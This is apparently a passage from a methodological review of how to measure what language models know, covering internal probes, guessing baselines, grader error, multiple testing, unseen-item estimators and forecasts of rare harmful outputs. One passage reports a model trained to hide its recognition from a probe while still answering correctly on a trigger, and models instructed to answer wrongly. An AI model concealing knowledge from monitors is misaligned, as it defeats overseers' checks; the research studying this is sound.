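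A probe could learn to favour tidy, official-looking names. The correct training examples used the database's wording, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. Every gold answer added by hand also used the database's wording, so this preference would help a gold answer such as "Volvo Buses" against a set of sampled answers. Classifiers that look at which words appear give weaker evidence about form, because they are poor at detecting this preference and may also miss a word shared between question and answer. A classifier based on length, capital letters and shared words would be a more direct check.

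An answer's form can help indicate whether it is correct. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six features of an answer's text, including its length and its use of negation and hedging, to predict correctness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. These features reached an AUC of 0.715 without a language model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The names in the *Inside-Out* questions leave less room for hedging and negation, but they can still differ in length and style.

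*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found an even stronger effect when models wrote out the conclusions of logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the model's internal states. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a classifier could spot many errors from the text alone.

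They also tested a simpler task in which the model only had to say whether a given conclusion followed. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes all 1,200 times, though half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Most of this information was also in the output, where the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The model leaned so far towards yes that "yes" always scored higher, but moving the cutoff for the gap raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was just 0.008 higher than that of the yes–no gap.

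Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their results do not establish this for *Inside-Out*, whose data they did not rerun. A shifted cutoff changes yes-or-no verdicts but not the order of the candidates, and K depends only on that order. P(True) uses the same kind of information as the yes–no gap, but ranked factual answers less well than the probe did.

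However, a different prompt might have improved P(True). Gekhman and colleagues asked the models to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that replacing words with arbitrary letters could badly distort the larger models' scores. In one arrangement, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Their letters had the opposite meanings to those in *Inside-Out*, so this may not have happened there. Repeating the comparison with "yes" and "no", and with the options in both orders, would be an easy way to find out. The choice of prompt matters because the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every output-based score, and *Inside-Out* tried only three.

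Another experiment by Villuri and colleagues suggests a way to control for the form of an answer. The model was given a list of moves for an ant on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. Every wrong position was the correct one for some other list of moves, so a classifier that saw only the proposed positions performed exactly at chance. On short paths, the smallest model's probe had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the yes–no gap. On long paths, which the model could not follow, neither was much above chance. An evaluator could do the same with the never-sampled answers by adding the gold answers to other questions as decoys. If the probe ranked other people's spouses first about as often as the right one, it would be responding to the style of the database's answers.

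### Whose knowledge is it?

Even a probe that ignores form may detect something other than the model's own memory. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier using features of the question, such as its year, subject and length. Researchers often omit this control.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or, as a control, a second model's. The two kinds of probe usually worked about equally well, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one model answered correctly, probes using the model's own activations did about 5% better on facts and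 no better in mathematics.

These results don't refute *Inside-Out*, because predicting success from a question is a different task from ranking its answers. They do suggest comparing its probe with one on an unrelated model. If the second probe ranks the candidates just as well, the ranking may rely on common knowledge or general plausibility. For a private code, a model that has never encountered the code would be an especially good comparison.

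*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) is the closest independent test of recognition. It adapts a police technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto takes the average difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect options, then finds the option in a new question whose activations lie furthest in that direction. Dingeto told eight models to answer questions wrongly, and the method still identified the right one of four options 70–87% of the time on questions the models knew, compared with 28–40% on those they did not.

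Two results ease the doubts about probes. Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that identified the right option 82% of the time, and ten questions can hardly teach a probe the facts in the rest of the test. The form of the options is also a poor explanation for the high scores. After Dingeto used an unlearning method on one model, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions, although the text of the options had not changed.

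Dingeto also let the method choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, which is very close to best-of-n. It picked a correct answer 71% of the time, against 54% for a classifier that saw only the text, 56% for choosing the most common answer and 42% for chance. The test covered one model and included only questions for which that model had produced at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The advantage over choosing the most common answer is much larger than in *Inside-Out*, but the questions and candidate sets differ too much for a direct comparison.

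These probes work on models that nobody has trained to evade them. When Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition, the score fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer correctly when given a trigger.

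## Ruling out lucky guesses and grading errors

Repeated sampling, temperature sweeps and best-of-n all depend on counting correct answers. A small count could come from a model guessing or from a careless grader accepting a few wrong answers, so an evaluator has to work out how many answers would be marked correct if the model knew nothing.

### How often guessing succeeds

If a question has m equally likely options and a model guesses afresh each time, the chance that at least one of k guesses is right is

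pass@k from guessing = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

A model that guesses at random among four options has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. With 200 countries and 1,000 tries, the chance is 99.3%, so a model that had never heard of a person would almost certainly name the right country at least once. For a ten-digit code, the chance of guessing correctly in 1,000 tries is one in ten million.

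A minimum success rate helps only if it is above the guessing baseline. A model that guesses evenly among 30 answers is right 3.3% of the time on every question, so it scores 100% on Cover@τ for any τ below that.

The number of options is often a matter of judgement. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), which calculates a uniform baseline for a set of abstract puzzles, warns that the result depends on which answers the evaluator counts as possible. It also warns that uninformed guessing can beat a uniform baseline. A model that favours common answers can do so without using anything in the question.

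### Guessing without reading the question

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how well this kind of guessing works on real benchmarks. An earlier experiment had found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. Yona and colleagues suspected that many benchmark answers were easy to guess, since the most frequent answers in MATH's training set are 2, 1 and 3, so the improvement might not mean that small models have a great deal of hidden ability.

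The enumeration baseline submits the k most common answers to the training questions for every test question, without reading the question. Its pass@k is the share of test questions whose correct answer is among those k. A mixture strategy takes one, five or ten samples from the model and fills the remaining attempts with the most common training answers. Both were tested on 128 MATH problems and on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of questions about people, places and works, with up to 1,000 attempts per question.

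They also rescaled each model's coverage, which is another name for pass@k, to show how much it adds to enumeration:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − enumeration's coverage) / (1 − enumeration's coverage)

A value of 1 means the model solves every problem, 0 means it matches the list, and a negative value means it does worse than the list. All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list on MATH.

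Llama-3-70B did much better. With 1,000 attempts it solved 97% of the problems and enumeration solved 73%, giving a normalised coverage of about 0.89. The mixture strategy reached 91% with only ten samples from the model. Taking the other 990 attempts from the model instead of a fixed list therefore added six percentage points, or about eight problems out of 128. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 attempts, the mixture and sampling only from the model tied at 83%.

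On EntityQuestions, enumeration eventually beat all four models tested, including Gemini-1.5-Pro, but the result depended on the type of question. Gemini-Flash did worse than enumeration when asked which position an athlete plays, a question with only 52 distinct answers in the training set, but better when asked about someone's child, which had 9,608.

Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. In a problem about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model multiplied two by five for no apparent reason, set the result equal to 4x, and concluded that x was 5. That is the right answer to the problem, although the equation gives 2.5. The sample is small, and the exact 95% interval for the share of solutions with wrong reasoning is 55% to 99.7%. Ten solutions from one model also don't show that stronger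 models reach right answers through wrong reasoning. In the earlier experiment, researchers checked 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%.

The baseline has an advantage over any sampled model because it never repeats an answer, while a thousand samples from a model may contain only a few dozen different ones. A model that has learned some of the answers can therefore still fall below the baseline because its samples repeat. Drawing the baseline's guesses at random, with repeats, in proportion to their frequency in the training set would match sampling more closely. An answer that makes up 0.1% of the training set would then turn up within 1,000 tries only 63% of the time.

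Enumeration also uses the benchmark's own training answers, but on MATH, listing the positive integers from 1 upwards did about as well for the first 100 guesses. Enumeration works only for short answers from a limited range.

Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know an answer or can do little better than guess. Their coverage figures cannot establish this, because a model and the baseline list can solve the same problem for different reasons. If the answer is 2, the list gets it on the first try, but a model may have worked it out. The baseline shows that high coverage is weak evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show which of a model's answers were guesses.

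### Weighing hits against luck

For a single question, an evaluator can compare knowledge with guessing by calculating a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result | the model knows) / P(result | the model does not know)

A ratio above 1 favours knowledge, and a ratio below 1 favours guessing. Suppose a model that knows the answer has a success rate of p₁ and a guessing model has a rate of p₀. For c correct answers in n independent samples,

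LR = (p₁/p₀)^c × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−c)

The person's nationality came up three times in 1,000 samples, which is consistent with guessing. With 200 equally plausible countries, p₀ is 0.5%, so guessing should produce about five correct answers on average, and three or more 88% of the time. If knowledge would raise the success rate to 1%, the likelihood ratio of knowledge to guessing is about 0.05, meaning the result is about 19 times more likely under guessing. The ratio exceeds 1 only if a model that knows the answer would give it less often than a guesser, as a model that withholds it might. Even then, the ratio is at most 1.6, which is very weak evidence of knowledge.

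For the ten-digit code that came up once, p₀ is one in ten billion. If p₁ is one in 1,000, the ratio is about 3.7 million. That is generous, because one in 1,000 is the rate that best fits the result. If the evaluator instead treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely for a model that knows the code, the chance of exactly one hit in 1,000 samples is 1/1,001, and the ratio is about 10,000, which is still strong evidence.

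How far it should move the evaluator depends on how plausible the knowledge was beforehand:

odds after the result = odds before the result × LR

A ratio of 10,000 raises a prior probability of 1% to 99%. If the code was on paper in a safe, and the evaluator put the prior probability that the model had encountered it at one in a million, the same ratio raises that probability to only 1%.

These calculations treat luck as the only alternative to knowledge. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, such as leaving the code in the prompt, that would explain the result as well as knowledge does, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however long the code is. Beyond a certain point, checking the prompt and software for mistakes strengthens the evidence more than using a longer code.

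A large number of hits on one question can also mislead. A model that knows nothing about a person may still have a favourite guess and answer "Portugal" in 300 of 1,000 samples. If the person happens to be Portuguese, the formula counts these as 300 independent lucky guesses and returns an enormous ratio. But all 300 hits depend on a single coincidence, that the model's favourite is the right country, which has a 1 in 200 chance if 200 countries are equally plausible. More samples cannot raise the correct ratio much above 200 on such a question, so the evaluator needs more questions.

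### Choosing a control

A negative control repeats the test in a setting where the model cannot know the answer. The success rate there measures the combined effect of guesses, hints and grading errors. The first four methods in the table measure this baseline rate, and the last two examine the correct answers.

| Method | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched false facts: count how often the model gives chosen wrong answers of the same kind | Codes, dates and names with many equally natural alternatives | The false answers may be less natural than the true one |
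| Facts from after the training cutoff | News, books and other dated material | Later texts may repeat earlier ones |
| A model known to lack the fact | Planted secrets and unlearning | A comparable model may not exist |
| Shuffled questions: mark each answer against the key to a different question | Large sets of similar questions with popular guesses | Shuffling removes clues in the question as well as knowledge |
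| Checks of the reasoning | Mathematics and other problems solved in steps | Simple recall has no steps to check |
| Related questions that need the same fact | Facts with consequences, such as a nationality | A clue or a favourite guess may help with all of them |

Shuffled questions are good at exposing favourite guesses because they show how often the model names a country whoever the question is about. The earlier comparison of France and Bhutan did the same using probabilities instead of samples. Shuffling cannot separate knowledge of a person from a guess based on a clue such as a Swedish-sounding name. Testing for that requires asking about invented people with similar names.

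Asking related questions in separate conversations can show that a correct answer was not an accident of wording. A model that connects someone with Peru should sometimes answer "Lima" when asked for the capital of that person's home country. These questions are less useful for detecting a model that favours Peru only by chance, because it will also answer "Lima".

A control has to go through exactly the same procedure as the real test. Cooper and colleagues' work on matched comparisons shows why. Other researchers had searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. They found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then did the same with a statement the basketball player Jalen Brunson made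 during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this procedure cannot show that it did.

Controls can also include text that the model may have seen in training. One of the recent novels that Cooper and colleagues used as a control repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was available before the cutoff. This raises the baseline and makes the test too conservative, so they removed the quotations they could verify. Using a model known to lack the fact as the control avoids this problem. In their earlier study of copyrighted books, Cooper and colleagues ran Phi 4, which had not trained on those books, on the same passages. The retrained model that "leaked" on 62% of questions about invented authors shows how high such a baseline can be.

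### A disputed case

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes what can happen without these controls. It criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose main result is that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on books by one author, then tested them on other books. They split each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length. The fine-tuned model then expanded each summary 100 times in the author's style.

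A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, which together contain about 100 times as much text as the book. The researchers counted a word as reproduced if any output contained it within a run of five or more words that matched the book. If a phrase appeared once in the outputs and six times in the book, they counted it as reproduced in all six places.

Cooper objects that five words are far too few, since the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries could also leak the text. The researchers excluded five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but a summary that mentions two cups in a kitchen can still lead a model to write "two cups on the table". They ran no negative control to measure how many matches would arise without memorization.

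These objections do not show that the models had memorised little. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are genuine, and says the published details are not enough to tell how inflated the headline figure is. Running the same procedure on a novel published after the training cutoff would give a direct estimate of the inflation. If that novel scored 60%, most of the reported coverage could be explained without memorisation.

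### Can a judge check the reasoning?

When a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can require the steps to be correct as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does this with CoT-Pass@k, which uses the pass@k formula but counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. Another language model usually judges the chain.

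In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether the judges notice errors. They made controlled edits to 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. The table shows how often each judge accepted the edited solutions. R1-distill is the judge from the original CoT-Pass@k work.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
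|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle, final answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong one throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no detectable effect on acceptance, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered it by only 3 to 8 points. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the reasoning agreed with it, which suggests that they mostly checked whether the two matched. The researchers did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, and a lenient judge might reasonably treat one altered number as a slip. But that would not justify acceptance in the last row, where the reasoning supports a false answer.

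An AI judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a correct answer wasn't a guess. When correct answers are rare, say three samples in 1,000, a person can simply read all the correct samples instead.

### When the grader is wrong

Graders make mistakes about final answers too. If a grader accepts 0.5% of wrong answers, it will mark about five of 1,000 samples correct even when the model never answers correctly. Blind guessing among 200 countries would produce about the same number of correct answers.

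Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and s the share of right answers that it accepts. The true success rate is then

p = (share of samples accepted − f) / (s − f)

If a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the raw score is too high whenever the true success rate is below 75%. When right answers are rare, the raw score is nearly always too high.

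Correcting the success rate for grading errors works poorly for a single rare answer. Suppose the grader accepts six of 1,000 samples, never rejects a right answer, and has accepted five of 1,000 other answers known to be wrong. The corrected success rate is 0.1%, but its standard error is about 0.33 percentage points, so the model may have given the right answer once, several times or never.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. For a grader that accepts every right answer, it is

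false share = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the true success rate is 0.1% and the grader accepts wrong answers at a rate f of 0.5%, five out of six accepted answers are wrong. For a fixed f, this share grows as correct answers become rarer. Rao and colleagues checked for such errors on mathematics problems by having human experts and two language models re-examine solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted.

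| Attempts needed before the verifier accepted a solution | Judged wrong by human experts | Judged wrong by DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Judged wrong by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Human graders judged that nearly half of the successes that were hardest to get were false, and both language models failed to catch at least half of these false successes. A success found only after hundreds of attempts deserves even more suspicion.

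A grader with high overall accuracy can still accept many wrong answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' study of hidden knowledge, the grader was right about 99.8% of the time on questions about manufacturers, yet about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Across the study, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so even a tiny error rate meant that many were accepted. Accepting only exact matches would have prevented this but missed 60–81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question.

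An evaluator also cannot assume that other graders have similar error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, cites one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and a specialised verifier that accepted only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, wrongly accepted an average of 80.6% of responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

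Asking for more verdicts may not help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, however, majority voting reduced false acceptances by about a quarter.

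The most practical remedy is to have software grade the answers first and a person read every answer it accepts. The reader should not know which model or condition produced each answer. The marking rules should also cover responses that list several candidates, since "Peru, Chile or Bolivia" contains three guesses in one sample. To catch right answers that the grader missed, the evaluator can search the rejected samples for the correct name or code. Exact matching works well for a ten-digit code once the program has removed spaces and punctuation.

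### Searching many facts and confirming the hits

An evaluator who tests enough facts will find some impressive results by luck. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out that 60 tests at the 5% level should produce about three false findings even if there is nothing to find. Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 answers about each of 1,000 people from a model that guesses evenly among 200 countries. The model should name the right country about five times per person, but for about 30 people it will do so ten or more times. Any of these 30 results would look like knowledge if the evaluator reported it alone.

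The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00005 to keep the chance of any false finding below 5%. This standard makes sense when a single false finding would do serious harm, for example when each fact is a different person's private record.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

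p-value at rank r ≤ (r/m) × q

and accepts every result up to that rank. Here q is the false discovery rate the evaluator will tolerate.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 codes and ranks each by log-probability among 9,999 random alternatives. A code that ranks 20th out of 10,000 has a p-value of 0.002, so if the model knew none of the codes, about two would rank in the top 20 by luck. If 40 rank there, the procedure accepts all 40 at q = 5%, because 40/1,000 × 0.05 = 0.002. The evaluator can then say that the model probably knows most of these 40 codes, but can't tell which ones it doesn't know.

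The number of controls limits what such a search can find. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), a study of memorised images, notes that with N controls the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). Its audit tested 61 images against 300 controls, so no p-value could be below about 0.0033. At q = 5%, the standard procedure could accept either no images or at least five, so it would have missed a single memorised image. In the example with codes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is above the Bonferroni threshold. A code could pass only if there were at least 19,999 alternatives.

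To check the whole procedure, the same study set aside 61 of the controls, treated them as suspects and compared them with the other 239. Any discovery among the 61 would have been false. An evaluator can do the same with facts that the model cannot know. The check is useful because p-values based on shared controls are not independent. According to *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), the classical Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under certain kinds of positive dependence, but not under every kind of dependence.

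Whichever correction the evaluator uses, they should test the selected facts again on fresh samples, having set the prompt, the number of samples and the pass mark in advance. If they draw another 1,000 samples for each of the 30 people who passed the first search by luck, only about one of those people will reach ten correct answers again. Someone whose country the model really names 1.5% of the time has a 93% chance of reaching ten. The evaluator should calculate the success rate from the fresh samples alone, as when choosing a temperature.

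A rare answer may need a much larger second batch. If the code has a success rate of one in 1,000, the second batch should contain about 3,000 samples, because another 1,000 could easily contain no successes.

A hint in the prompt, a faulty grader, or a favourite answer that happens to be correct will produce the same hits in fresh samples, so resampling alone cannot expose these errors. The confirmation run should therefore use a reworded prompt that someone has checked for hints, and a person should read the accepted answers. To test for favourite answers, the evaluator can ask about new people, both from the same country and from others, and see whether the model's answers change with the person.

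## Predicting what further samples would show

An evaluator who cannot draw more samples may still want to predict what they would show. For a prompt that calls for a list, the evaluator may want to know how many items the model has yet to name. If many people will use the model, the evaluator may care more about how strongly the worst of their prompts will bring out some behaviour. If an event never occurred in testing, the evaluator may want its actual probability instead of only an upper limit. A method that solves one of these problems is usually little help with the others.

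### How many answers remain unseen

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 times to name an obscure theorem, and 40 answers each appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of these answers, called singletons, by the number of samples. The result estimates the total probability of all answers not yet seen (*Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process*, 2026). Here it is 40/1,000, so the next answer has about a 4% chance of being new.

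To see why this works, imagine drawing one more sample. The order of the 1,001 samples is arbitrary, so the chance that the last one is a singleton equals the expected share of singletons among them all. But the last sample is a singleton exactly when nothing before it was the same, which means that it is new. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact identity for n samples, where p_y is the probability of answer y:

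expected singletons in n + 1 samples / (n + 1) = Σ p_y (1 − p_y)^n

The right-hand side is the chance that the next answer is new, added up over every possible answer.

A new answer may be wrong, and the 4% includes invented theorems and misspellings. If a particular code never appears in 1,000 samples, the 0.3% upper limit on its probability is already much tighter. Singletons are more useful for measuring how varied the wrong answers are, and wide variation suggests guessing.

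Predicting how many new items a longer run would produce is harder. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would yield. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe the answer that Good and Toulmin's 1956 formula gives:

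118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a second run t times as long as the first, with n₁ items seen once, n₂ seen twice and so on, the formula is

new items = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

The formula works well up to t = 1. Beyond that, the powers of t make the later terms very large. For a return trip twice as long as the first, the fifteenth term alone would be 196,608 species. Smoothed versions of the formula shrink these later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothing allows reliable predictions for t up to the order of log n, and that no method can go further for every possible distribution. For 600,000 samples, the natural logarithm of n is about 13.

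### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed formula to estimate how many theorems and diseases language models know. Their method, KnowSum, starts by sending a model the same prompt many times. They asked for 20 theorems in each of 30,000 requests and 50 diseases in each of 3,000, at temperature 1. A program then discards names that it cannot find in outside sources, which were Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki for theorems and a medical database for diseases. It merges different names for the same item, counts how many items appeared once, twice and so on, and estimates the number unseen:

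unseen = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k

h_s = −(−t)^s × P(at least s successes in k tries, each with probability 1/(t + 1))

Li and colleagues set t to 100 and chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing which predicted held-out data best. The table shows their results for eight of the nine models.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
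| Llama 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

ChatGPT-3.5's answers included more theorems than ChatGPT-4o's, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider the estimated ranking more plausible because the newer model was trained on more text.

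To test the method, they hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. The published totals are extrapolations to 100 times the original data, far beyond both this test and the range that Orlitsky and colleagues proved reliable.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates level off at around t = 80. However, the formula's estimates level off with any data. With k = 8, the weights h₁ to h₈ approach 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1 as t grows, so the estimate approaches a fixed number even if the model could keep naming new theorems indefinitely.

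These large weights also make the estimate unstable. With k = 8 and t = 100, the weights for items seen twice and three times are about −26 and 52. If ten theorems had each been seen three times instead of twice, the estimate would rise by nearly 800.

Some of the published totals contradict each other. The totals for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases that affect specific parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The totals for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, a category that includes theorems. With errors this large, the gap of 125 theorems between the two ChatGPT models is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

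### Knowledge or variety?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated total is 201 theorems, against 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude is unlikely to have learned so many fewer. In 30,000 lists of 20 theorems, it named only 120 different ones that passed the check. The gap probably arose because Claude kept repeating the same familiar names, while the small Llama model varied its answers more.

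Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having, and grouped similar answers. The small Llama model gave 770 distinct answers, DeepSeek-V3 gave seven and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave three. Li and colleagues attribute the low counts to less varied generation, which would also lower a count of theorems.

The estimate also depends on the sampling settings and the prompt. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 and removing a top-p limit of 0.9 increased both the number of theorems named and the estimated total, as did clearer instructions and longer lists. None of these changes gave the models new knowledge, so a KnowSum total, like a success rate, describes one prompt under one group of settings.

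The totals can also be too high, because Li and colleagues did not measure how many real theorems a model could name by guessing. A model that attached the word "theorem" to mathematicians' surnames would sometimes name a real one, and a model with varied output would have more chances to do so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. A fairer comparison would ask each model to state every theorem that any of the models named, with some invented theorems mixed in.

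Asking for lists creates a further problem, because a model that has named a theorem is unlikely to name it again in the same list. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, compares such data to packs of trading cards, where the packs are independent of each other but the cards within a pack are not. Eriksson proved that the Good–Toulmin formula remains accurate for such data when t is at most 1, as long as pack size is limited.

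For much larger t, Eriksson assumes that the probabilities of rare items follow a power law. If S is the number of distinct items seen so far, the prediction is

new items = S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where α = n₁/S

Suppose a model has named 1,000 items, 200 of them only once, so α is 0.2. Drawing 100 times as many further samples should produce about 1,500 new items, and drawing 1,000 times as many, about 3,000. This estimate keeps growing as samples are added, while KnowSum's has to level off, and the samples already collected are not enough to tell which pattern is right.

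Eriksson distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given time. KnowSum presents its totals as estimates of the first, but its validation supports only short-range predictions of the second.

### The worst of many prompts

A model that behaves well on 1,000 test prompts may still misbehave on one of the millions it receives after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the test prompts most likely to elicit them. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This is the success rate p, with the unwanted behaviour counted as a success.

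They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n future prompts, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n.

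Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10^−6), and the highest is one in 10,000 (10^−4). The magnitude of the exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%. Extending this trend reduces it by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts should then be about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, although no tested prompt exceeded 0.01%.

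The main experiment covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most forecasts, the researchers calculated the log-probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a key word in it, so checking the forecasts against the full set took little computation. They compared their method, which uses only the ten highest scores, with a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

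| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among future prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit does worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the extremes. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they make a model look safer than it is.

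An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the average includes some very large misses. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers searched full sampled answers for key words. The average error was 0.17, but the prompts that mattered had to produce the behaviour within a few hundred samples, so their probabilities were higher and left less room for error.

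The third row of the table matters because many small risks add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

An evaluator could adapt this method to the ten-digit code by calculating the code's probability after each of 1,000 differently worded questions, then forecasting the highest probability among 100,000 such questions. The evaluator would also need to run the same forecast for several random codes as a baseline and check the prompts for hints.

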